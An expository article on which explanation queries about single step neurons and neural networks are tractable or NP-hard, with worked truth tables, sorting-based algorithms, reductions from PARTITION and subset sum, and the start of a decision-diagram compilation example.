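# How hard it is to explain neural networks and single neurons: which questions are NP-hard and which become tractable

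## Neurons and networks as Boolean functions, and what it means for a question to be hard

The computational complexity of explanation is the study of how much computing it takes to answer precise questions about a trained model. The models are mostly classifiers, which are programs that use parameters learned from data to sort cases into two classes, such as loan applications to grant and to refuse. Someone might ask which facts in an application were enough for the refusal, or how few of them would have to change for the program to grant the loan. Many popular explanation tools answer such questions approximately and without guarantees. Researchers in this field, usually called formal explainable AI, want answers that are guaranteed to be correct, which take more computing time. For a single artificial neuron, some of these questions can be answered quickly and others are intractable in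 the worst case. Nearly all of them are intractable for networks of neurons, unless the network is restricted in some way.

### The step neuron

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into an output. The simplest kind is the step neuron, or perceptron. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and threshold T:

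f(x) = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

Many papers replace the threshold T with a bias b = −T and compare the sum plus b with zero, which defines the same neuron.

A step function has no slope for a training algorithm to follow, so engineers train the neuron with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and replace it with the step function afterwards. Kennedy, Kindo and Choi (2023) point out in *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* that this replacement amounts to rounding the sigmoid's output.

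When the inputs are themselves 0 or 1, the neuron is a Boolean function: a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every setting of yes/no inputs. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use a small example with three inputs A, B and C, which outputs 1 exactly when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Three inputs have eight settings, few enough to write out.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
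|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

If C is 0, one of A and B is enough to reach the threshold; if C is 1, it takes both. As a logical formula, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the neuron is

[¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B].

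This is a majority vote among A, B and "not C", which is hard to see from the decimals. The decimals are also more precise than the function needs. No sum in the table falls between 0.10 and 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same outputs. The simpler neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same outputs too. Questions about what a neuron does depend only on its table, and two neurons with different weights can have the same table. Small whole numbers can sometimes replace long decimals, which will matter a good deal for computing time.

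Kennedy, Kindo and Choi, among others, code "no" as −1 instead of 0. Their example A + B − C ≥ ½, with inputs of −1 and +1, has the same truth table as the one above. Changing the code changes the weights and the threshold but not the class of functions.

### From one neuron to a network

A feedforward network passes the outputs of some neurons to others, without loops, until a last neuron gives the answer. If every neuron is a step neuron and the network's inputs are 0 or 1, all the values passed between neurons are also 0 or 1, so the whole network is a Boolean function too. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) explains that replacing each neuron with an equivalent logic circuit, and connecting the circuits as the neurons were connected, turns the network into one large circuit.

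A network can compute functions that no single neuron can. One example is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. For a single neuron to compute it, the weights of A and B would each have to reach the threshold alone, and the threshold would have to be above zero because the output for A = B = 0 is 0. The two weights together would then exceed the threshold, so the neuron would output 1 on A = B = 1, where it should output 0. Three neurons are enough. The first outputs h = 1 when A + B ≥ 1, the second outputs k = 1 when A + B ≥ 2, and the third outputs 1 when h − k ≥ 1.

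In most modern networks, the inner units are not step functions. A common unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so the values passed between layers are not limited to 0 and 1. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, still treat these networks as Boolean functions by keeping the inputs at 0 or 1 and making the last unit a step. The step loses nothing, because a trained two-class network already decides by whether the number reaching its last unit is above or below a cut-off. Restricting the inputs to 0 or 1 is a real limitation, but less severe than it might seem, since Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) note in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that many of their results carry over to real-valued inputs.

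Once a model is a Boolean function, any question about it can in principle be answered by writing out its truth table and checking the rows. But with n inputs the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is 8 for three inputs and about a million for twenty. Shi and colleagues worked with black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. That makes 256 inputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible images, roughly 10⁷⁷. A computer that checked a billion images a second would need more than 10⁶⁰ years. A test set cannot replace the table, because it holds only a tiny fraction of the possible images and a guarantee has to cover all of them. Any practical method must work from the weights or from some compact rewriting of the function, without visiting every row.

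### The questions

An explanation query is a precisely stated question about what a model does, on one input or on all inputs. Barceló and colleagues introduce theirs with the example of a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. The editor could give a rejected author three replies, each answering a different query. The first is that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The second is that any paper over ten pages in a font under 11 points is rejected, whatever else it contains. The third is that the journal accepts one in twenty of the papers that don't cite it.

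The minimum change for an input x is the smallest number of values in x that must flip to change the output, giving an input y with f(y) ≠ f(x). Shi and colleagues call this number the robustness of x, and set it to infinity for a function whose output never changes. In the three-input neuron, take A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. Any single flip leaves the output at 1, but setting both A and B to 0 changes it to 0, so the minimum change is 2.

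The editor's remark about pages and fonts is a sufficient reason, meaning a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. For the same input, A = 1 and B = 1 together are a sufficient reason, because the output is 1 for either value of C. A = 1 alone is not sufficient, because the row A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 gives 0. Checking a proposed reason and finding a good one are separate queries, and "good" can mean either minimal or minimum. A minimal sufficient reason stops being sufficient if any part is dropped, while a minimum one has the fewest parts possible. The neuron 2A + B + C ≥ 2 shows the difference. When all three inputs are 1, the pair B = 1, C = 1 is a minimal reason, since neither value is sufficient alone. It is not a minimum one, because A = 1 is sufficient by itself.

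The query behind the one-in-twenty reply is counting completions, in which we fix some inputs and count the ways of filling in the rest that make the model output 1. With A = 1 fixed in the three-input neuron, three of the four completions give 1. This corresponds to a probability of three quarters if B and C are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Real inputs seldom meet that condition (neighbouring pixels tend to match), so the count describes the function better than it describes the inputs the model will receive in practice.

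All of these queries start from one input or part of one. Others concern the whole model, such as whether it ever outputs 1 and whether it outputs 1 more often than 0. The three-input neuron outputs 1 on four of its eight inputs, so the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no. Another such query asks for the minimum number of flips needed to change the output, averaged over all inputs. For this neuron, two of the eight inputs need two flips and the other six need one, so the average is 1.25.

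Researchers call questions about one decision "local" and questions about the whole model "global", and many questions come in both forms. A set of inputs is a global sufficient reason if their values determine the output on every row of the table. Each decision of the three-input neuron has a sufficient reason made up of two input values, but the only global sufficient reason is all three inputs, because any two inputs can take values that leave the output dependent on the third. Bassan and colleagues found that whether the local or global form is harder depends on the kind of model and on the question.

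### Reductions and complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length n of the input. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a neuron, the input length includes the digits of its weights. A weight of 1,000,000 has only seven digits, so a method that takes a million steps to process it is slow by this measure, even though it would be practical.

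NP contains the yes/no problems whose yes-answers are quick to check once someone supplies the right evidence. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) compares them to jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true. Checking a given setting is quick, but finding one that works may take a long search. Minimum change becomes a problem in NP when we set a limit k and ask whether at most k flips can change the output. The evidence for a yes-answer is the changed input. We can find the minimum itself by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes.

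A problem in NP can still be easy, because everything in P is also in NP. Some problems also turn out to be easier than they looked. Testing whether a number is prime was known to be in NP from the 1970s, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is in P, as MIT Technology Review recounts. To show that a problem is hard, one needs a reduction, which is a fast translation of one problem into another. If every SAT question translates into a question about neurons with the same answer, then a fast method for the neuron question would also give a fast method for SAT, so the neuron question is at least as hard as SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, so a reduction from SAT is enough to prove that a problem is NP-hard. A reduction in the other direction, from neuron questions to SAT, would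 show only that neuron questions are no harder than SAT.

Shi and colleagues reduce the tautology problem, which asks whether a formula f is true for every setting of its n variables, to the problem of computing minimum change. The reduction adds a new variable L to form f ∨ L, then asks for the minimum change from any setting with L = 1, where the new formula is true. If f is a tautology, so is f ∨ L, and no set of flips can make it false. If f is false for some setting, moving to that setting and switching L to 0 makes f ∨ L false, which takes at most n + 1 flips. A fast method for computing minimum change on formulas would therefore give a fast test for tautologies.

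Tautology belongs to coNP, the counterpart of NP in which no-answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. For tautology, that evidence is a single setting that makes the formula false. Checking a sufficient reason has the same form, since one completion that changes the output refutes it. Finding a short sufficient reason is more involved, because it requires deciding whether there is a small set of values such that every completion keeps the output. This pattern of "there is" followed by "every" defines the class Σ2p, which contains the problems solvable in NP with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step.

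Problems that involve counting have their own complexity classes. #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the pieces of evidence, rather than only deciding whether one exists, as in NP. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of the candidates succeed. NP^PP is NP with an oracle for PP, and a typical problem in it is to decide whether some choice makes most of the remaining possibilities succeed.

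| Class | Standard problem on logical formulas | Question of the same form about a model |
|---|---|---|
| P | Is the formula true for this one setting? | What is the output on this input? |
| NP | SAT: does some setting make it true? | Is the output ever 1? Can at most k flips change it? |
| coNP | Tautology: does every setting make it true? | Is this set of values a sufficient reason? |
| Σ2p | Is there a setting of some variables for which every setting of the rest makes it true? | Is there a sufficient reason with at most k parts? |
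| PP | MajSAT: do more than half of the settings make it true? | Is the output 1 more often than 0? |
| #P | #SAT: how many settings make it true? | How many completions give 1? |
| NP^PP | E-MajSAT: is there a setting of some variables for which more than half of the settings of the rest make it true? | Are there at most k values that keep the output the same for most completions? |

The right-hand column shows the form of each question, which sets an upper bound on its difficulty. The same question may be easy for a simple enough kind of model.

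P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside Σ2p. NP also lies inside PP, which lies inside NP^PP. #P does not fit neatly into this chain because its answers are numbers. But a fast way to count would also answer all the other questions in the table. Once we have a count, we can check whether it is zero or more than half, and a well-known theorem extends this to Σ2p and beyond. Complexity theorists believe that each step up is a real increase in difficulty, but nobody has proved this for any of them.

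Even approximate counting can be hard. Suppose that, for some class of functions, deciding whether a function ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Then, as *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) notes, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of inputs that give 1 to within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the true count is zero, so it would answer the NP-complete question.

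### What a hardness result claims

The claim that an NP-hard question has no fast method assumes that P and NP differ, which nearly all researchers believe but no one has proved. The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption. It holds that 3-SAT, the version of SAT for formulas whose clauses have at most three variables, takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, and The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports the reactions of the two computer scientists who had proposed it around 25 years earlier. OpenAI's paper presents an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time and even counts the solutions. The proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithm is not polynomial, as Root.cz's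 *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, so the meaning of NP-hardness is unchanged. A refutation does affect results that relied on the hypothesis to argue that a problem needs exponential time, not just more than polynomial time.

Hardness also describes the worst case over a whole family of models. "Minimum change is NP-hard for networks" means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method gives the right answer for every network and every input. A particular small network can still be easy. The three-input neuron's truth table has only eight rows, so anyone can read the answers off it. The result also doesn't rule out a method that is quick on most of the networks people actually train. The networks in hardness proofs are built to encode a formula or a graph, and a network that learned to tell a 0 from a 1 may look nothing like them. Shi and colleagues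 answered several worst-case intractable questions exactly for trained networks with 256 inputs, by rewriting each network as a circuit on which the questions are easy. A hardness result is therefore a good reason to stop looking for a method that is fast on every network, but it doesn't reliably predict how long a particular computation will take.

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

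People often call linear models and decision trees interpretable and deep networks opaque, usually without saying what they mean. Barceló and colleagues proposed an exact comparison. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another with respect to a query Q if answering Q is in some complexity class K₁ for the first and K₂-hard for the second, where K₁ is strictly easier than K₂ under standard complexity assumptions. For example, if minimum change is in P for perceptrons and NP-hard for ReLU networks, perceptrons are more interpretable for that query.

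The proposal makes it possible to prove things about interpretability, and for most of the queries Barceló and colleagues studied, the proofs agree with the folklore about networks. But it measures the work of a computer. They do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that most definitions in the literature refer to human understanding, which is subjective. Running time is measured relative to the size of the model, so a query that takes time proportional to that size counts as easy even for a decision tree with a million nodes, though nobody could read the tree. An exact answer can also be useless to a person if the shortest sufficient reason for a decision has two hundred parts.

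They acknowledge other limits: the analysis is worst-case, it covers only questions about single decisions, and the ranking depends on the query. Even among the simple models, perceptrons rank above decision trees for finding a shortest sufficient reason but below them for counting completions, so neither can be called more interpretable without specifying a query.

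## One neuron: which questions are easy and which are NP-hard

In a step neuron, each input adds its own amount to the sum regardless of the other inputs, which makes several questions easy. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0. The neuron outputs 1 on some setting of its inputs exactly when this largest sum reaches the threshold. The opposite values give the smallest sum, and the neuron outputs 0 on some setting exactly when that sum is below the threshold. For the three-input neuron 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, the sums run from −1.05 to 2.10, so both outputs occur. Checking whether a neuron ever outputs 1 therefore takes one pass through the weights, whereas the same question for logical formulas is SAT.

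Checking a proposed sufficient reason is just as quick. The check fixes the values in the reason and sets each remaining input to whichever value pushes the sum towards the other output. If the output stays the same in this worst case, no other values of the remaining inputs can change it, so the reason is sufficient.

### Finding small changes and short reasons by sorting

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use the example of a program that decides university admissions from four yes/no facts: whether the applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and has good enough grades (G). Their program is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each fact as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this classifier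 is a step neuron in another notation. With their error rates, it comes to roughly

5.4W + 2.2F + 1.3E + 5.6G ≥ 8.7.

An applicant with all four facts in their favour has a sum of 14.5, and the program admits them. To find the fewest changes that would lead to a rejection, we can flip the facts one at a time, starting with the one that lowers the sum most. This works because no set of k flips can lower the sum by more than the k largest drops combined. Losing G lowers the sum by 5.6 to 8.9, which is still an admission. Losing W as well lowers it by another 5.4 to 3.5, which is a rejection, so the minimum change is 2.

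Barceló and colleagues use this ranking to prove that minimum change is in P for perceptrons. When the output is 1, they define an input's importance as the amount by which flipping it would lower the sum, which is its weight if its value is 1 and minus its weight if its value is 0. They ignore inputs with negative importance, since flipping them would raise the sum. When the output is 0, the signs reverse.

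A shortest sufficient reason comes from a similar ranking. Start with nothing fixed, so that every input may take its worst value, and let m be the resulting sum (for 0/1 inputs, m is the total of the negative weights). Fixing an input at its actual value raises this worst-case sum by some amount δᵢ. The amount is the absolute value of the weight if the actual value favours an output of 1, and 0 if it is already the worst value. A set P of input values is a sufficient reason for an output of 1 exactly when

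m + (the sum of δᵢ over the inputs in P) ≥ T.

Adding facts in decreasing order of δᵢ until the total is high enough therefore gives a shortest reason. For the applicant above, m is 0, and G and W together guarantee a total of at least 11.0. No single fact guarantees the required 8.7, so "good grades and work experience" is a minimum sufficient reason.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proved that this greedy method is optimal for every linear classifier, including those whose inputs have several categories or a range of values. The method takes roughly n log n time for n inputs, most of it spent sorting. The earlier method of Shih and colleagues for naive Bayes classifiers could take exponential time and space.

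Marques-Silva and colleagues work through the example of a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or older from which of four radio stations they like. It classifies one listener as young even though they like the third station, which is more popular with older people. That value counts against the prediction, so its δ is 0 and it comes last in the ranking. The values for the first two stations have δ of 6.43 and 5.90. Their total of 12.33 just exceeds the 12.26 needed for the prediction, so those two values are a shortest reason.

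Sorting finds a shortest reason because each part adds one to the reason's length, so choosing the most valuable parts first is always best. This is a special case of the knapsack problem, one version of which is to choose items that reach a required total value at the lowest total cost. That problem is NP-hard when the costs can differ, but sorting solves it when every item costs the same. Sorting also solves minimum change, where every change counts equally. If some changes take an applicant more effort than others, and the applicant wants the least total effort instead of the fewest changes, the full knapsack problem returns and sorting no longer solves it.

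Someone may want to see all the minimal reasons, not just one shortest reason. The applicant with four facts in their favour has three: G and W; G, F and E (9.1); and W, F and E (8.9). For other neurons, there can be far more. Bassan and colleagues consider a neuron with n weights of 1 and a threshold of half of n, rounded down. When all its inputs are 1, any set of that many inputs is a minimal reason. With 20 inputs there are 184,756 such sets, and the number grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

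No method can print an exponentially long list in polynomial time, but a method can have polynomial delay, which means that the wait for each new item is polynomially bounded. Marques-Silva and colleagues achieve this with a search that goes down the sorted list, takes or skips each value, and stops taking values once the total is high enough. The total was too low before the last value was added, and that value is the smallest, so removing any value would make the total too low again. The set is therefore minimal. The search skips a value only if the values after it can still make up the shortfall, so every branch it follows leads to a reason. For the applicant, it first finds G and W. Then it goes back and skips W, which gives G, F and E, and then skips G instead, which gives W, F and E. If it skips both, the total can only reach 3.5, which is too low, so the search ends.

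### Whether 1 is the more common output

It is NP-hard to decide whether a neuron outputs 1 more often than 0 over all settings of its inputs. The largest and smallest sums do not help much, because the answer depends on how many sums fall on each side of the threshold. The proof is short and starts from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ can be split into two groups with equal totals.

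Use the numbers as the weights of a neuron with threshold 0, and code its inputs as −1 and +1. The neuron outputs 1 when

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ 0.

Every setting of the inputs splits the numbers into two groups, those with x = +1 and those with x = −1, and the sum is the difference between the two totals. Now flip all the inputs at once. The sum changes sign but keeps its size, so the settings form pairs with opposite sums. In most pairs one sum is positive and the other negative, which gives one output of 1 and one of 0. The exceptions are pairs in which both sums are zero. Both settings then give 1, because a sum of 0 reaches the threshold. If Z is the number of settings with a sum of zero, the neuron outputs 1 on

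2ⁿ⁻¹ + Z/2

of its 2ⁿ settings. This is more than half exactly when Z is above zero, which means that the numbers have an equal split. A fast method for answering the majority question would therefore solve PARTITION.

Two small neurons show both cases. One has weights 3, 1 and 2, and the other has weights 3, 1 and 1.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum with weights 3, 1, 2 | Output | Sum with weights 3, 1, 1 | Output |
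|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −6 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The numbers 3, 1 and 2 can be split equally, because 3 = 1 + 2. Two settings therefore give a sum of zero, and the neuron outputs 1 on five of the eight settings. The numbers 3, 1 and 1 can't be split equally, because they add up to 5, which is odd, so the neuron outputs 1 on four of the eight settings.

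Shih and colleagues give this proof for naive Bayes classifiers, adapting an argument from Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014). They use it to show that compiling such a classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. Their threshold is strict, so a sum of exactly zero gives 0, and if an equal split exists, 1 is the less common output instead of the more common one.

The extension to 0/1 inputs and to other thresholds, worked out here and not taken from a paper, needs only algebra. An input z that is 0 or 1 corresponds to x = 2z − 1. Substituting this shows that a neuron with 0/1 inputs, weights wᵢ and threshold T has the same truth table as a neuron with −1/+1 inputs, the same weights and the threshold

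T′ = 2T − (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Converting in the other direction, to 0/1 inputs, turns the two neurons in the table into 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3 and 3A + B + C ≥ 2.5. The counts stay the same, so the majority question is NP-hard for 0/1 inputs too.

If T′ is zero or negative, flipping all the inputs turns every output of 0 into a 1. So 1 is more common than 0 exactly when some setting of the inputs gives 1 both before and after the flip, meaning that its sum lies between T′ and −T′. If T′ is positive, 1 is never more common than 0, and the hard question is whether 0 is more common. This is true exactly when some sum lies strictly between −T′ and T′. Fixing T′ in advance makes neither question easier. If all the numbers in a PARTITION problem are multiplied by a whole number larger than |T′|, every nonzero sum moves out of the range, and only an equal split, whose sum is zero, can fall inside it.

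The neuron 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 has T′ = −0.01. This lies between −0.85 and 0.85, the sums nearest to zero, so half of the neuron's outputs should be 1. Its truth table does have four 1s and four 0s.

This calculation also shows that the majority question is in NP for a neuron, since one setting with a sum in the right range is enough evidence for a yes-answer. For logical formulas the same question is MajSAT, which is complete for PP. (Counting exactly how often a neuron outputs 1 is still #P-complete.)

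The result has limited practical importance. Z can be as small as 2, in which case a neuron with 50 inputs outputs 1 on just one more than half of its about 10¹⁵ possible input settings. Sampling random settings would quickly show that the outputs are close to evenly divided, and few people would care about the one extra setting. But the answers to some questions depend on a single setting, and the same arithmetic makes those questions hard.

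### Inputs that never matter

In the neuron with weights 3, 1 and 1, the output is 1 exactly when the first input is +1. The other two inputs can change the sum by at most 2, which is too little to offset the 3, so they have no effect on the output even though their weights are positive. Raising the last weight from 1 to 2 makes both of them matter, because together they can balance the 3.

An input is used if flipping it changes the output for some setting of the other inputs, and unused otherwise. Telling which is hard because an answer would also solve the PARTITION problem. Suppose we build the neuron from a PARTITION problem with threshold 0, as before, and add one more input with weight ½. The original weights are whole numbers, so the extra input can change the output only if the other terms add up to zero. It is therefore used exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups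 with equal sums. With weights 3, 1, 2 and ½, setting the first three inputs to +1, −1, −1 makes their terms add up to zero, so the fourth input determines the output. With weights 3, 1, 1 and ½, the first three terms always add up to at least 1 or at most −1, so the fourth input never matters.

Shi and colleagues state that deciding whether an input of a neuron is unused is NP-hard, and point to a reduction similar to the one for compiling. Strictly, the NP-complete question is "is this input used?", because a yes can be proved by giving one setting of the other inputs at which flipping this input changes the output. Bassan and colleagues prove that "is this input unused?" is coNP-complete. A fast method for either question would answer the other, so "NP-hard" is accurate in the looser sense that many papers use.

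Still, if an input is used, every input whose weight has the same or a larger absolute value is used too. For positive weights and 0/1 inputs, suppose that input j is used and that input i has at least as large a weight. Then some setting of the other inputs leaves the sum below the threshold when j is 0 and brings it up to the threshold when j is 1. If i is 0 in that setting, switching on i instead of j also reaches the threshold. If i is 1, switching i off and j on keeps the sum below the threshold, and switching i back on then reaches it. Negative weights work the same way once 0 and 1 are swapped for their inputs. The unused inputs are therefore always those with the smallest absolute weights, and the hard part is finding the cut-off.

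Bassan and colleagues connect unused inputs to fairness, where a protected feature such as gender should play no part in decisions. If a lender's neuron gives gender a weight of zero, it doesn't use gender. A small nonzero weight is inconclusive, because it may be too small ever to change a decision, or it may make the difference between a loan and a refusal for a few combinations of income, debt and age. Random testing could easily miss those combinations.

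### How close any setting comes to the threshold

For one setting, the distance to the threshold is easy to calculate, since it is the difference between the sum and T. Kennedy and colleagues ask about all settings at once. Given a linear classifier and a number ε ≥ 0, is there a setting x with

|T − (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)| ≤ ε?

We can use the answer to tell how far the neuron's parameters can safely change. If no setting comes within ε of the threshold, moving the threshold by up to ε changes no output. Rounding the weights is also safe if the inputs are −1 or +1 and the absolute rounding errors add up to at most ε. For the neuron 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 with 0/1 inputs, the sum closest to the threshold is 0.10, which is 0.42 away. The answer is therefore no for ε = 0.4 and yes for ε = 0.42.

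Kennedy and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a setting whose sum is close enough to the threshold proves that the answer is yes. To show hardness, they reuse the PARTITION neuron, with −1/+1 inputs and a threshold of 0. When ε = 0, the question becomes whether some setting makes the sum exactly zero, which is PARTITION.

Parity sometimes gives a quick proof that no input falls exactly on the boundary. When the weights are whole numbers and the inputs are −1 or +1, flipping an input changes the sum by twice its weight, so the sums are either all even or all odd. Kennedy and colleagues trained a classifier with 784 inputs to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. Its sums and threshold had opposite parity, so none of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images could fall exactly on the boundary. Parity also shows that 3, 1 and 1 cannot be split equally, because their total is odd. But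 matching parity does not guarantee an exact hit, since 5, 1 and 2 have an even total and cannot be split equally either.

### Local and global questions about linear models

Finding a shortest reason for one decision takes little more than sorting, but the global version is hard. Bassan and colleagues worked out the complexity of the local and global forms of several questions. These are their results for perceptrons, which are linear models.

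| Question | About one decision | About the whole neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | P | coNP-complete |
| Is this input redundant? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this input necessary? | P | P |
| What share of the completions keeps the output the same? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

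One construction proves all the coNP-hardness results in the table. It reduces from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a list of positive whole numbers add up to a target t. PARTITION is the special case in which the target is half the total. The neuron has a 0/1 input for each number, with that number as its weight, plus an extra 0/1 input with weight ½. Its threshold is t + ¼, so the extra input can change the output only when the other weighted inputs add up to exactly t.

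Take the numbers 3, 5 and 7. With the target 8 the neuron is

3A + 5B + 7C + ½D ≥ 8¼.

Since 3 + 5 = 8, D matters when A and B are 1 and C is 0: the sum is 8 without D and 8½ with it. With a target of 9, the threshold is 9¼, and D never matters because no selection of the numbers adds up to 9. So A, B and C form a global sufficient reason when the target is 9 but not when it is 8. This is why checking whether inputs form a global sufficient reason is as hard as showing that no selection adds up to the target.

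The construction also applies to finding a small global sufficient reason. With a target of 8, the neuron uses D. Since D has the smallest weight, the neuron then uses all four inputs, and a global sufficient reason must include them all. With a target of 9, three inputs are enough. Deciding whether three are enough is therefore just as hard.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every Boolean function has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, made up of the inputs that it uses. Someone could find it by starting from all the inputs and removing them one at a time, in any order, keeping each removal that leaves the set sufficient. For a neuron, the difficulty is that each check of whether the set is still sufficient may be intractable. For a single decision, the checks are fast, and the ranking gives a shortest sufficient reason directly, even though there can be exponentially many minimal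 ones.

Checking redundancy is hard even for a single decision. An input is redundant for a decision if it belongs to none of that decision's minimal sufficient reasons. In the neuron with the target 8, when all four inputs are 1, the values of A, B and D form a minimal reason, because their weights add up to 8½ and dropping any of them brings the total below 8¼. D is therefore not redundant. With the target 9, D belongs to no minimal reason, so it is redundant. Being able to list the minimal reasons with polynomial delay does not make redundancy easy to check, because the list may be exponentially long and a reason that contains D may appear only at the end.

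Both forms of necessity are easy to check. An input is necessary for one decision if every sufficient reason contains it, which Bassan and colleagues show is the same as saying that flipping it alone changes the output. Checking this takes two evaluations of the neuron. An input is globally necessary if flipping it changes the output whatever the other inputs are. For a neuron, the largest and smallest sums of the other terms are enough to check this. The first input of the neuron with weights 3, 1 and 1 is globally necessary. Few inputs of a real model would be, because the output would have to depend on that input alone.

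These results support Christoph Molnar's argument in his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Bassan and colleagues cite, that the weights of a linear model can help to explain its individual decisions but may not explain its behaviour as a whole. Bassan and colleagues also find that the global questions about sufficient reasons and redundant inputs are coNP-complete both for a single neuron and for a network with many layers, although the same questions about one decision become harder with hidden layers.

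### Why readable weights are not enough

Kennedy and colleagues accept that each weight of a linear model has a clear meaning, but point out that the behaviour of a model with meaningful weights may still be impossible to verify.

The gap between the two comes from the threshold. An input's effect on the sum depends only on its own weight, but its effect on the output also depends on whether the other inputs can bring the sum close enough to the threshold. For a question about a single decision, the other inputs' values are known, so an explanation can usually treat the weights one by one. The answer to a question about all decisions depends on which totals the weights can form in combination. In the table above, the second input has weight 1 in both neurons, but it affects the output of only one of them because another weight differs.

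With three weights, anyone can check whether the smallest one ever affects a decision by trying every combination of inputs. But for 300 weights of 50 digits each, no known method is guaranteed to answer this in a reasonable time, even though every weight is visible. The difficulty depends on the numbers being long. If the weights are small whole numbers, many combinations give the same total, so a program can keep track of the totals instead of the combinations.

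## Compiling one neuron into a decision diagram

A program that keeps track of totals can record them in a decision diagram, which makes it quick to answer questions that are hard to answer from the weights. This is an example of knowledge compilation, which means rewriting a function once, perhaps with a lot of computation, in a form that makes many queries fast.

A neuron is usually compiled into an ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD. Each node of an OBDD tests one input and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. To find the output, a program starts at the top node and follows the edges that match the input values until it reaches one of two end points, the 1-sink or the 0-sink. Every path tests inputs in the same order and never tests one twice, though it may skip some. In a reduced diagram, no two nodes represent the same function, and no node has both edges going to the same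 place. Each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order, so different compilation algorithms that use the same order produce the same reduced diagram.

### The neuron with weights 3, 1 and 2

A decision diagram for the neuron 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 0, with inputs of −1 or +1, can test the inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. If x₁ is +1, the condition becomes x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ −3. This always holds, because −3 is the smallest possible sum, so the edge goes straight to the 1-sink. If x₁ is −1, the condition becomes x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 3, which depends on x₂ and x₃, so the edge leads to a node that tests x₂.

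If x₂ = +1 at that node, the remaining condition is 2x₃ ≥ 2, so the edge goes to a node that tests x₃. If x₂ = −1, the condition is 2x₃ ≥ 4, which is impossible, so the edge goes to the 0-sink. The complete diagram has three nodes.

| Node | Condition that remains | Edge for +1 | Edge for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 0 | 1-sink | node x₂ |
| x₂ | x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 3 | node x₃ | 0-sink |
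| x₃ | 2x₃ ≥ 2 | 1-sink | 0-sink |

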